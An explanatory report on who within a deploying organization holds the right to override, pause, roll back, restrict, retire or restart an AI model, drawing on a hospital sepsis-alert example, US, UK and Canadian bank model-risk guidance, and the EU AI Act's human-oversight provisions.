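# Who may override, pause or retire an AI model inside the organization that uses it

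## What does it mean to override, pause or retire a model?

The deployer of an AI model is the organization that uses it in its own work, and the provider is the firm that develops or supplies it. The deployer's staff override a model when they reject, change or reverse a single output but keep the model in use. They pause it when they take it out of use for a time and leave the decision on restarting it for later. They retire it, or "decommission" it in banking terms, when they withdraw it permanently. People usually call all of these actions "human oversight", a term that doesn't specify who may take each one.

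Suppose a hospital uses the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released this version in 2022. By August 2025, organizations running 731 hospitals were using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Every 15 minutes, the software computes a score from 0 to 100 for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert appears.

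### Seven decisions about one model

Overriding an alert affects one patient, and the doctor has little time to decide. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognizing septic shock or probable sepsis. Where sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, they suggest a limit of three hours from first suspicion. They rate the evidence for both limits as very uncertain. To judge the alert, the doctor needs the patient's test results, history and present condition, and will usually be right to dismiss it. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and calculated that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours. A doctor can also override the model by treating a patient it has scored as low-risk.

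Changing the alert threshold is an overlay, a standing adjustment that affects every patient the model scores from then on. The change can usually wait some weeks while analysts compare past scores with which patients developed sepsis. A hospital cannot simply copy another hospital's threshold. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. The Michigan threshold would have flagged roughly 6,100 of 32,642 encounters in four months, and about 5,300 of those flagged did not involve sepsis.

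Hospitals can also mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one fires. Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the load on staff, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that the model performed little better than chance when alerts were muted for eight hours. The study covered 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. Performance probably fell because early false alarms muted later alerts for patients who were about to develop sepsis. Tufts had not adapted the model to its own patients, and muting might reduce an adapted model's performance less.

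A restriction limits where, for whom or for what the hospital may use the model, for instance to the emergency department alone. It affects the patients of the excluded wards and can normally wait for a proper analysis. That analysis needs results broken down by ward, which are hard to find. Wong and colleagues think, based on differences between sites, that the model is better at catching sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that begins in the hospital. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 at Emory, where 72% of cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 at Michigan, where 39% did. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) They did not measure performance by ward, so a hospital that wants to restrict the model has to measure it itself.

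A pause affects every patient the model scores, which at Michigan would mean about 270 new encounters a day. If a software update has corrupted the scores, somebody may have to order a pause within hours, on incomplete evidence of a fault. That person also needs to know how staff will look for sepsis in the meantime, because hospitals can come to depend on the alerts. Wong and colleagues could not silently test the old and new versions side by side for this reason. A less disruptive form of pause is silent mode, in which the software keeps computing scores but hides them from clinical staff, so the hospital can collect evidence without acting on it. Tufts ran the model this way during the study.

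Rollback replaces the running version with an earlier one. It affects as many patients as a pause and may be as urgent, but the alerts continue. It requires a working earlier version and some idea of how well that version performs. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had both, because they kept the first version running silently after switching to the second. They also had a reason to hesitate before rolling back, since the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites and the second's from 0.82 to 0.92.

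Retirement affects every future patient and can take months. The hospital has to know what depends on the model and what will replace it. A better replacement does not settle the matter: more than 100 organizations still used the first version in August 2025, although the second beat it at every site and every threshold that Wong and colleagues examined. (Those sites had tuned the second version to their own data, and the gap may be narrower elsewhere.)

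Restarting a paused model exposes as many patients to it as the pause protected. A restart is seldom as urgent as a pause, though the hospital goes without alerts in the meantime. Whoever holds the restart right, the authority to put the model back into use, needs to know what went wrong and whether the repair works, preferably from running the model in silent mode first.

Much of this information must be recorded before it is needed. Without a version log, for example, nobody can tell which version a rollback should restore. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for clinical AI, recommends that hospitals keep a version and change log, set monitoring criteria in advance, and write procedures for recalibration and restricted use. It also recommends a named clinical owner and an oversight body with members from several professions.

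### Decision rights

A decision right is the recognized authority to make a given decision without asking anyone else's permission. It differs from technical access. The analyst who maintains the hospital's record system may be able to switch off the sepsis alerts without having the right to do so, while the medical director has the right but may not know how. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines right and access when it describes an overseer's authority as a matter of "granted access or permissions". That description may be adequate for designing software, but it is inadequate for deciding who may stop a model, because it would count both the analyst and the director as having authority when only the director has the right to switch off the alerts.

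A duty to report a problem is weaker than a decision right. A nurse who notices that the model flags every patient recovering from surgery may be required to tell the safety team, but the model keeps running until somebody else acts. This division of labor can work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) counts handing an intervention over to others as part of oversight. But the nurse's report protects patients only if someone who is allowed to pause the model reads it in time.

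Accountability comes after the event. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. A hospital can hold a doctor accountable for following a bad alert even if it never gave the doctor a workable way to reject it. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Accountability can also discourage people from using a right they do hold. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand because they doubt they could explain themselves well.

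### Formal and real authority

Even a clear decision right may not settle who decides. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Their model has a superior and a subordinate who choose among several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. At least one project would be very bad for each of them. The superior's favorite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favorite is worth only αB to the superior on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. By putting in effort, the superior learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. If the superior has formal authority, the superior's expected payoff is

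E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of the superior's effort.

The first term covers cases where the superior is informed and picks the best project, whatever the subordinate proposes. The second covers cases where only the subordinate is informed. The superior then approves the proposal, because αB is greater than zero and choosing without information could turn out far worse.

For example, the superior could be a medical director, with a data team proposing changes to the sepsis threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the director understands the options 20% of the time, the team understands them 80% of the time, and α is 0.7. The director then makes an informed choice in 20% of cases and approves the team's proposal without being able to assess it in 64%. In the other 16%, neither knows enough to suggest anything. The director's expected benefit, before subtracting effort, is 0.65B.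 It would be 0.2B if the director rejected every proposal that he or she could not assess. Rubber-stamping is therefore sensible when the director does not understand the options, and it gives the team real authority over most threshold decisions even though the team has no formal authority.

Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency shift more real authority to subordinates, because both leave the superior less time to learn. Closer supervision makes the superior more likely to overrule, which reduces the effort the subordinate puts into finding good options. When their interests diverge enough, the subordinate also does better by withholding information. If some proposals would do harm and the subordinate can prove which ones, a superior who lacks information can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides that proof. The medical director doesn't need to understand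 gradient-boosted trees, the type of model that Epic uses, to insist on seeing how many sepsis patients the new threshold would miss. Bank supervisors build on a similar idea in what they call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed.

They also analyze an arrangement in which the subordinate starts work without prior approval and the superior may stop it later, but stopping it causes some loss. The superior then steps in only when letting the work continue would cause a greater loss. If a hospital committee can pause the sepsis model only after clinicians have come to rely on it, the committee will tolerate faults that would have led it to reject the model at the outset.

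### Three layers of oversight

No one in the hospital has all the information that the seven decisions require. The doctor sees one patient closely but can't tell whether the model has been getting worse since the spring, while the safety team can see that trend but doesn't see the patient. Gaube and colleagues address this by dividing oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight means watching individual outputs and stopping, changing or overriding them before harm occurs. Systemic oversight means reviewing many cases together, and it leads to retraining, redesign or changes in how people use the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. The layers describe roles, so one doctor may use the model, override it and report a pattern of errors to the systemic layer, where a cluster of overrides is a warning sign.

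Gaube and colleagues apply the scheme to an AI tool that looks for bleeding and stroke in head scans. The sepsis decisions fit the same layers, though in the radiology case some of them have no one assigned.

| Decision in the sepsis example | Layer | Who may take it in the radiology case |
|---|---|---|
| Override one alert | Real-time | The radiologist reading the scan |
| Change the threshold | Systemic | Senior radiologists with safety and design staff |
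| Restrict to some wards | Systemic | A governance committee; regulators may also restrict use |
| Pause | Systemic | The clinical lead |
| Roll back | Systemic | Nobody named |
| Retire | Systemic if the hospital chooses, compliance if a rule compels it | Regulators may withdraw approval; nobody named for a voluntary withdrawal |
| Restart | Systemic, and compliance if approval has lapsed | Nobody named |

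A different person or group could hold the right to pause a model. In the same paper's air traffic example, controllers and their supervisors may disable a malfunctioning system immediately, because a committee would take too long. In the radiology example, the systemic layer reviews its data weekly or monthly, and after incidents. A hospital whose sepsis model can fail overnight would need someone on duty with the right to pause it, even if the committee keeps the right to restart it.

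### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person in any of these roles is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, above all a wish to reduce the risk. On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, and all four are matters of degree.

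A doctor lacks causal power when a dismissed alert returns with the next score, 15 minutes later, until giving in is the quickest way to clear the screen. The committee also lacks it when it votes for a pause and the request waits three weeks in the IT department's queue. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options and compare them to a stop button that does not work.

Even with a report, the committee may lack the information it needs to judge the model. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the model in two ways on the same hospitalizations. Taking the highest relevant score for each stay gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience, gave 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one. A committee that receives only the first pair of figures has little reason to consider a pause. Bedside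 staff may also lack information, because they may not know when a score is missing. The model gives no reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour. A nurse who does not know this may be wrongly reassured by the absence of an alert.

Self-control fails for more ordinary reasons, such as fatigue. Late in a night shift, a nurse who has dismissed two dozen false alerts clicks away the next one without reading it. The nurse has the button and the training, and would have acted on the alert if less tired.

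The model owner, who is accountable for the model's use and performance, may lack fitting intentions. If that person promised the board that the model would save lives, a pause will look like a personal failure, and waiting for another month of data will always seem prudent. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a hiring manager who must find the best candidates and also correct a screening tool's unfairness.

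None of the four conditions is permission, although Sterz and colleagues note that overseers typically have authority to influence the system. The records analyst sees the alerts misfire after an update, has the switch within reach, is wide awake and wants to protect patients. The analyst therefore meets all four conditions, but may still have no right to pause the model. The medical director has that right but sees one favorable summary a year, and will probably leave the model running until the analyst proposes a pause.

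## Who may stop a model under bank model-risk guidance?

Since at least 2011, bank supervisors have written about the gap between seeing a fault in a model and having the right to act on it. In April of that year, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on model risk, the harm that can follow when a bank bases decisions on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the text in 2017 with technical changes. On April 17, 2026, all three agencies replaced it with a looser text, SR 26-2, according to the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). Britain and Canada have their own guidance. None of the four texts names a person who may stop a failing model at once, but they differ considerably in how much authority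 they give the people who check models.

### Roles and authority in SR 11-7

At a bank that uses a model to estimate how likely a small business is to default on a loan, the head of small-business lending would typically be the model owner. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, its version of SR 11-7, gives the owner "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. The owner must ensure that the model is validated and approved, and must give the validators whatever information they need. The guidance does not cover whether the owner may switch the model off, though someone accountable for a model's use presumably may.

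Control staff, who might sit in the risk department, measure the risk, monitor limits and manage the validation process. They also hold the clearest decision right in the document: "Control staff should have the authority to restrict the use of models." The agencies also included this authority in their overview of good governance. Control staff may also let a model run before its validation is complete. Such an exception has to be temporary, and the agencies wanted other controls on it, such as limits on use and a timeline for finishing the validation, without which the model could stay in use unvalidated.

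Validators test whether the model performs as expected. They should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in the result. They have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to escalate their findings, but not to stop the model. A validator who finds that the loan model underestimates defaults among restaurants has to convince someone else to act. The agencies therefore expected the validators' superiors to have enough influence to get problems fixed promptly.

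Internal auditors verify that owners and control staff follow the bank's policies, evaluate how the bank sets and monitors limits on models, and judge whether validators have the standing and incentives to report problems. They report to the board and have no power over any single model. Senior managers write the policies, assign staff, review the validators' findings and take "prompt remedial action when necessary". The board is ultimately responsible, though it delegates most of the work. It should direct changes when model risk exceeds what it is willing to accept.

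If the finding about restaurants is a significant deficiency, the agencies wrote that "use of the model should not be allowed", or should continue only under very tight constraints until the bank has resolved the problem. If the deficiency is too severe to address within the model's framework, the bank should reject the model. The quoted clause doesn't identify who refuses permission. The natural reading is that control staff do, using their authority to restrict, but a bank could equally leave the decision to a committee, because the agencies let banks assign risk controls to individuals, committees or both. It is also unclear whether "restrict" includes a complete pause, and who decides that the problem is solved and the model may run again.

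That passage assumes that faults are found through validation, which takes time. If a data feed breaks on a Friday evening and the loan model starts approving everyone, the only relevant guidance is a general statement that banks should have procedures for responding to problems found through monitoring. Each bank must decide for itself who acts. SR 11-7 doesn't cover rollback either, except to advise banks to test an adjusted model against the original before switching to it.

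### Effective challenge

The agencies' guiding principle was effective challenge, which they thought required more than formal authority. In the FDIC text, it depends on incentives, competence and influence. People have stronger incentives to criticize a model if they did not build it, and if the bank's pay and culture support criticism. Competence means modeling skill and, for validators, familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the bank and support from higher management. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, explicit authority is formal authority, and stature and support help turn it into real authority.

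These requirements overlap with the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. Incentives correspond to fitting intentions, competence to epistemic access, and influence to causal power. None of the requirements corresponds to their fourth condition, self-control, perhaps because validators have weeks to reach a verdict.

The agencies also suggested judging validators' influence by whether there is a pattern of actual cases in which the bank appropriately changed a model, or its use of a model, because of validation. An examiner can check this from records instead of inferring it from an organization chart. If validators filed 40 serious findings over three years and the business changed nothing, they have little influence, whatever their titles and reporting lines. The test works less well when findings are few or small, because a bank whose validators seldom force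 a change may have weak validators or good models. A model owner can also build a reassuring record by conceding minor points and resisting major ones, so an examiner would have to look at what changed as well as how often.

Separate reporting lines may support independence, but the agencies wanted banks to judge it by actions and outcomes. Developers and users may do some of the validation work if an independent party reviews it critically and does additional checks.

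### Users' complaints and users' overrides

Loan officers know their customers, so they may notice when a model is wrong. The agencies welcomed their questions, which can force developers to explain and justify a model's design, but did not trust them to find every fault. According to the FDIC text, users' challenge "tend[s] to be asymmetric", because people are less likely to contest an outcome that gives them an advantage. For example, officers whose bonuses depend on how much they lend would complain when the model rejects a good customer but make the loan when it approves a bad one. If the developers listened only to these officers, each revision would make the model more lenient.

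Users may also do little to challenge a model because it hardly affects their results, because they expect a change to hurt their business line, or because change looks expensive or difficult. They may treat profits as proof that the model is sound. For these reasons, the agencies told banks to seek criticism from people outside the business line that uses the model.

In their model-risk guidance, bank regulators observed that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output based on their own expert judgment. The regulators treated each such override as a sign that the model has limitations or is in some respect not performing as intended. They said banks should document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track their results. If the override rate is high, or if overrides consistently improve on the model, the model often needs revision or redevelopment.

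A bank needs to know both how often loan officers override a model and how the overridden decisions turn out. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 1,000 applicants, and officers lend to 200 of them anyway. The model predicted that 24 of the 200 would default. If only 8 do, the officers evidently know something that the model doesn't, such as which firms have just signed a large contract. Adding that information to the model would help with every applicant, including those whose loan officer didn't think to ask. If 30 default, the officers have made matters worse. The override rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second the bank has more reason to limit overrides than to rebuild the model.

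Banks can track only some overrides in this way. When an officer rejects an applicant the model would have accepted, the bank never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. The bank has better data on loans that officers approve but the model would have rejected, and officers who earn a bonus for lending are also more tempted to make this kind of override.

SR 11-7 was more permissive about overlays. It allowed a bank to deliberately make a model's outputs more pessimistic to account for uncertainty, but the agencies warned that this was "not an excuse to avoid improving models".

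### What changed in SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) drops the sentence on control staff and the overview's reference to authority to restrict use. It still gives limits on use as an example of what a bank might do when an urgent business need leads it to use a model before validation is complete. That passage replaces the older one on temporary exceptions, but it omits the earlier timeline for finishing the validation and doesn't identify who imposes the limits.

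The agencies also removed the validators' explicit authority to challenge and escalate, along with the duties of senior management and the board. They replaced these with a general recommendation that banks define roles clearly, deal with conflicts of interest and identify who is responsible for key activities. Supervisors no longer tell banks to let their control staff restrict models, though banks may still do so.

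The advice on failing models is also softer. In 2011 the agencies told banks to stop using a model with significant deficiencies or to constrain it tightly. Under the new text, banks whose model deviates meaningfully from expectations "generally consider" adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it. An overlay is another option. None of these measures takes the model out of use, and the agencies did not address whether it should keep running while it is repaired. They also dropped the advice to review every model at least once a year, which had given banks a regular occasion to check whether each one still worked.

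The new text omits the passage on analyzing overrides and does not contain the word "override". Banks should still compare a model's outputs with what later happened. That comparison would show how well the loan model predicts defaults, but not whether loan officers improve on it. The agencies also removed the warning that users seldom contest favorable outputs. They now describe users' feedback only as a source of insight and encourage "constructive engagement" between users and developers.

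The revised guidance still calls for effective challenge, which requires expertise, independence and "the organizational standing and influence to effect any change". This is close to the old requirement, but the agencies no longer include a pattern of actual changes as the test of influence. They added that the quality of validation depends on its rigor and effectiveness rather than on how a bank organizes its risk management, which continues the 2011 view of independence.

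The new guidance also covers less. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some autonomy, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management should guide its controls on such tools. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, including a machine-learning version of the loan model. The exclusion is a limited change, because the 2011 definition of a model required quantitative output and would have fitted a chatbot that drafts letters poorly.

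The agencies state that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. The principle was not new, as the footnote also cites existing agency rules on supervisory guidance. An examiner therefore cannot criticize a bank merely because its control staff lack the authority to restrict models, but may have grounds to act if the bank leaves a broken loan model running until the losses threaten its safety.

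### The dispute over the looser text

The agencies' main argument, as the OCC put it, is that a practice that suits one bank may be inappropriate at another with different risks. The revision also draws on fifteen years of supervisory experience and comments from the industry. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, defends the revision more broadly. It presents SR 11-7 as a response to the danger of using bad models and SR 26-2 as a recognition that not using models is dangerous too. It argues that the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework.

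When control staff pause a sound loan model, the harm falls mostly on the lending business and on applicants who have to wait. If the same staff will take the blame for any model that fails, they have reason to be too cautious. A bank might therefore want the model owner or a senior manager to have a say before a restriction takes effect, at least when no harm is imminent.

Tailoring the guidance to different banks didn't require the agencies to delete the sentence on control staff. Under that sentence, a small bank could have assigned the authority to one person and a large bank to a committee. The sentence also gave relatively junior staff something to cite when the head of a profitable business objected. Without it, they must rely more on the bank's internal policy, which the bank can rewrite.

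Published criticism has focused on AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that the agencies left bankers to resolve many concerns about agentic AI themselves. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Others object to weaker supervision in general. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

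The effect of the deletion depends on how many banks keep the old authority in their own policies. It is too early to tell, since the change was made less than eight months ago.

### What supervisors have done since April 2026

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it as of early December 2026.

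By June, examiners had begun to ask banks about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September, the umbrella group of state bank regulators, which supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). That same month, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

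The most substantial document is the framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners on November 4 for what it calls "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how technically sophisticated the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that is allowed to initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

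This framework comes closer than SR 26-2 to specifying who may intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two kinds of human control in the framework. With a human "in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", a person actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A person with only the authority or only the practical means to intervene would not meet the second definition.

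Banks may also document in advance which circumstances call for human review or suspension. For more consequential or autonomous systems, they may test suspending the system and recovering from the suspension. They may give someone authority to approve a system at important stages of its life. Almost all of this is optional. Morrison Foerster notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. The summary does not identify a particular role that should hold the power to suspend.

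### A named senior manager in Britain

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect on May 17, 2024 for banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models.

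Each firm must identify a senior manager who has overall responsibility for managing model risk, and must record this in that person's formal statement of responsibilities. The manager should be the most senior person responsible for the risks from the firm's models. The duties may include ensuring effective challenge and taking prompt remedial action when total model risk exceeds what the board will accept. A supervisor therefore knows whom to call after a failure, but the requirement doesn't settle who may stop a loan model, because model owners, developers and users remain responsible for individual models.

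Firms must also have clear model approval authorities, which may be individuals or committees. Validators make recommendations to these approvers and should have access to the board or its committees to escalate concerns. The approvers should make sure the firm acts on the validators' recommendations. The firm's policies must include processes for "restricting, prohibiting, or limiting a model's use". The regulator observes that the effectiveness of control functions depends on their stature and authority, "for example to restrict the use of models". This is weaker than the equivalent sentence in SR 11-7 because it doesn't tell firms to give control functions that power.

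Under Principle 5, firms should consider restricting a model when validation reveals significant deficiencies, or when tests show that a significant breach of performance standards has occurred or is likely. They may allow the loan model only under strict controls, or prohibit it for specific purposes, such as loans to restaurants. The principle does not specify who makes that decision.

The same principle covers "post-model adjustments", which include overrides and overlays. Adjustments for material models or portfolios should have senior management's support and approval at the appropriate level. Independent reviewers should assess every adjustment, and reports should show the model's results with and without it. Firms should set triggers for validating and repairing a model after prolonged reliance on an adjustment. If they keep making adjustments for the same limitation, they should consider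 whether the model's design is flawed. The Prudential Regulation Authority thus reasons about overlays as the American agencies once did about overrides. It also lists override analysis among the tests for routine monitoring.

Principle 5 also treats continued use of a model that persistently breaches its performance measures as an exception. For material models, the firm must decide in advance how large a deviation it will tolerate and apply controls, such as using an alternative model, once the model crosses that threshold. The firm may still keep the model, but it must promptly tell senior management that it is doing so.

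### A model approver in Canada

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply its *Guideline E-23* to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, from May 1, 2027. Unlike SR 26-2, the guideline makes AI a central concern, and it mentions autonomous decision-making and models that reset their own parameters.

E-23 defines a model approver as the unit, individual or committee with authority to approve a model's use, typically after considering an independent reviewer's findings. The approver should make these decisions throughout the model's life, including whether the bank should keep using it. An approver who decides against continued use has in effect ordered a pause or retirement. The approver may also let the bank keep using a flawed model if compensating measures are in place or if the people involved justify using it. Riskier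 models should have more senior approvers.

This arrangement suits decisions that can wait for a review. A breach of performance limits should prompt a review, but if the approver is a committee that meets monthly, it cannot deal with the loan model on a Friday evening. For such cases, OSFI expects contingency plans, with escalation procedures, for a model that deteriorates or fails outright. It doesn't specify who may act during the escalation, and E-23 contains nothing like the kill function that European law requires for trading algorithms.

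OSFI also gives more attention to retirement than the other supervisors do. Its guideline, E-23, lists severe performance failure, repeated monitoring breaches and "excessive overrides" among the reasons to decommission a model, though it sets no figure for "excessive". SR 11-7 treated frequent overrides as a reason to revise or redevelop a model. Under E-23, the bank should alert everyone concerned before retiring a model. Afterwards, it should watch for effects on other systems and keep the old model for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, which would also make a rollback possible. E-23 does not specify who may order the retirement.

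| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011 to 2026) | SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, since May 2024) | E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for model risk overall | The board, which delegates to senior management | Whoever the bank chooses | The board and a named senior manager | Senior management |
| Who approves a model | Nobody named | Nobody named | An approval authority, either an individual or a committee | The model approver, who also decides on continued use |
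| Who may restrict a model | Control staff | Nobody named | Nobody named, but banks must have a process and control functions may hold the authority | Nobody named, but limits should reflect the model's risk |
| Who may pause a model at once | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Who may restart it | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | The model approver, by implication |
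| What overrides mean | Frequent or successful overrides suggest that the model needs revision | No mention | Recurring adjustments may point to a flawed design | Excessive overrides may justify retirement |
| Generative and agentic AI | No explicit exclusion, but outputs had to be quantitative | Outside the scope | No exclusion, and outputs may be qualitative | AI and machine learning are within the scope, including autonomous models |

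## What authority do laws on AI, data protection and trading require?

Bank guidance largely leaves each bank to decide who may stop a failing model. European Union law is stricter in places, but its rules are spread over three regulations. The AI Act covers AI systems that could seriously harm people. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers, among other things, decisions that software makes about individuals. A third covers algorithms that trade on financial markets. Britain has recently rewritten its version of the data protection rules, and the United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance and on instructions to federal agencies.

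### What the AI Act makes the provider build

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. Suppose an employer buys software that ranks applicants and rejects those at the bottom, and asks its recruiters to oversee it.

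Article 14 is mostly about design. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets its overseers understand what it can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output. The system must also let them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular case, to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

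A recruiter could disregard the output by reading the applications without looking at the ranking, override it by moving a rejected applicant onto the shortlist, or reverse it by withdrawing a rejection the software has already sent. The provider may build measures for this into the software, specify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. All of these abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a simple ranking tool may need less than a surgical robot.

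These features give overseers what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access, but they don't give anyone a decision right. For example, a recruiter's screen may have a working stop button that a manager has forbidden anyone to press.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate.

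### What the deployer must do

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define authority. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to the authority to carry out the overseer's role, but leaves open what that role includes. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organize their own staff and resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies.

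A separate paragraph, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to suspend use of the system if they have reason to consider that, even when they follow the instructions, it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the rules, "without undue delay". Poor performance alone doesn't trigger this duty, so an employer could lawfully keep a ranking tool that is no better than chance, provided it harms nobody's rights.

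The duty to suspend falls on the deployer as an organization. The Act does not specify who inside the organization decides to suspend the system or who may later resume its use. It is also unclear whose knowledge counts. If a recruiter notices that the software keeps rejecting people who have taken parental leave, the employer arguably has reason to consider that there is a risk, even if no manager has heard about it. An employer that gave recruiters no way to report such a pattern would struggle to plead ignorance, because it also has a duty to monitor the system.

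If EU financial services law already regulates a bank's internal governance, the bank satisfies the monitoring obligation by complying with those rules. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this also covers the duty to suspend, which is in the same subparagraph but is not obviously a form of monitoring.

### May the recruiter suspend the software?

The Act does not settle whether a person who oversees individual outputs may also suspend the whole system. Arguably they may, because Article 14 requires the provider to build a stop function for overseers, which would serve little purpose if they were not allowed to use it, and Article 26 requires that they have the necessary authority.

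There are also good arguments against this reading. Oversight may be divided among several people, and neither article requires each of them to hold every power. The duty to suspend falls on the deployer, which is free to organize its staff. "Stop" may also mean less than "suspend". A recruiter who halts the ranking for one vacancy has interrupted the system, but colleagues elsewhere in the company can keep using it.

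The most plausible reading is that the recruiter needs authority to reject outputs and to halt the software he or she is using when waiting would be dangerous. Under this reading, the employer may reserve a company-wide suspension for someone more senior, but that person has to be reachable quickly enough to prevent the harm. No court has tested this reading because the provisions do not apply yet.

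Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, criticizes both laws more broadly for paying too little attention to the quality of oversight and to how overseers fit into an organization's governance. Official guidance may fill some of the gap. In draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the European Commission (2026) promised further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, but these will not be binding either.

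A technical standard is also in preparation. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft that Germany's standards body published in August, has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and on bringing a system to a safe state. Other clauses cover reaction times and the review of oversight assignments. However, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on the same draft, the standard is primarily intended for organizations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore more likely to specify how a system can be stopped than which of the employer's staff may stop it.

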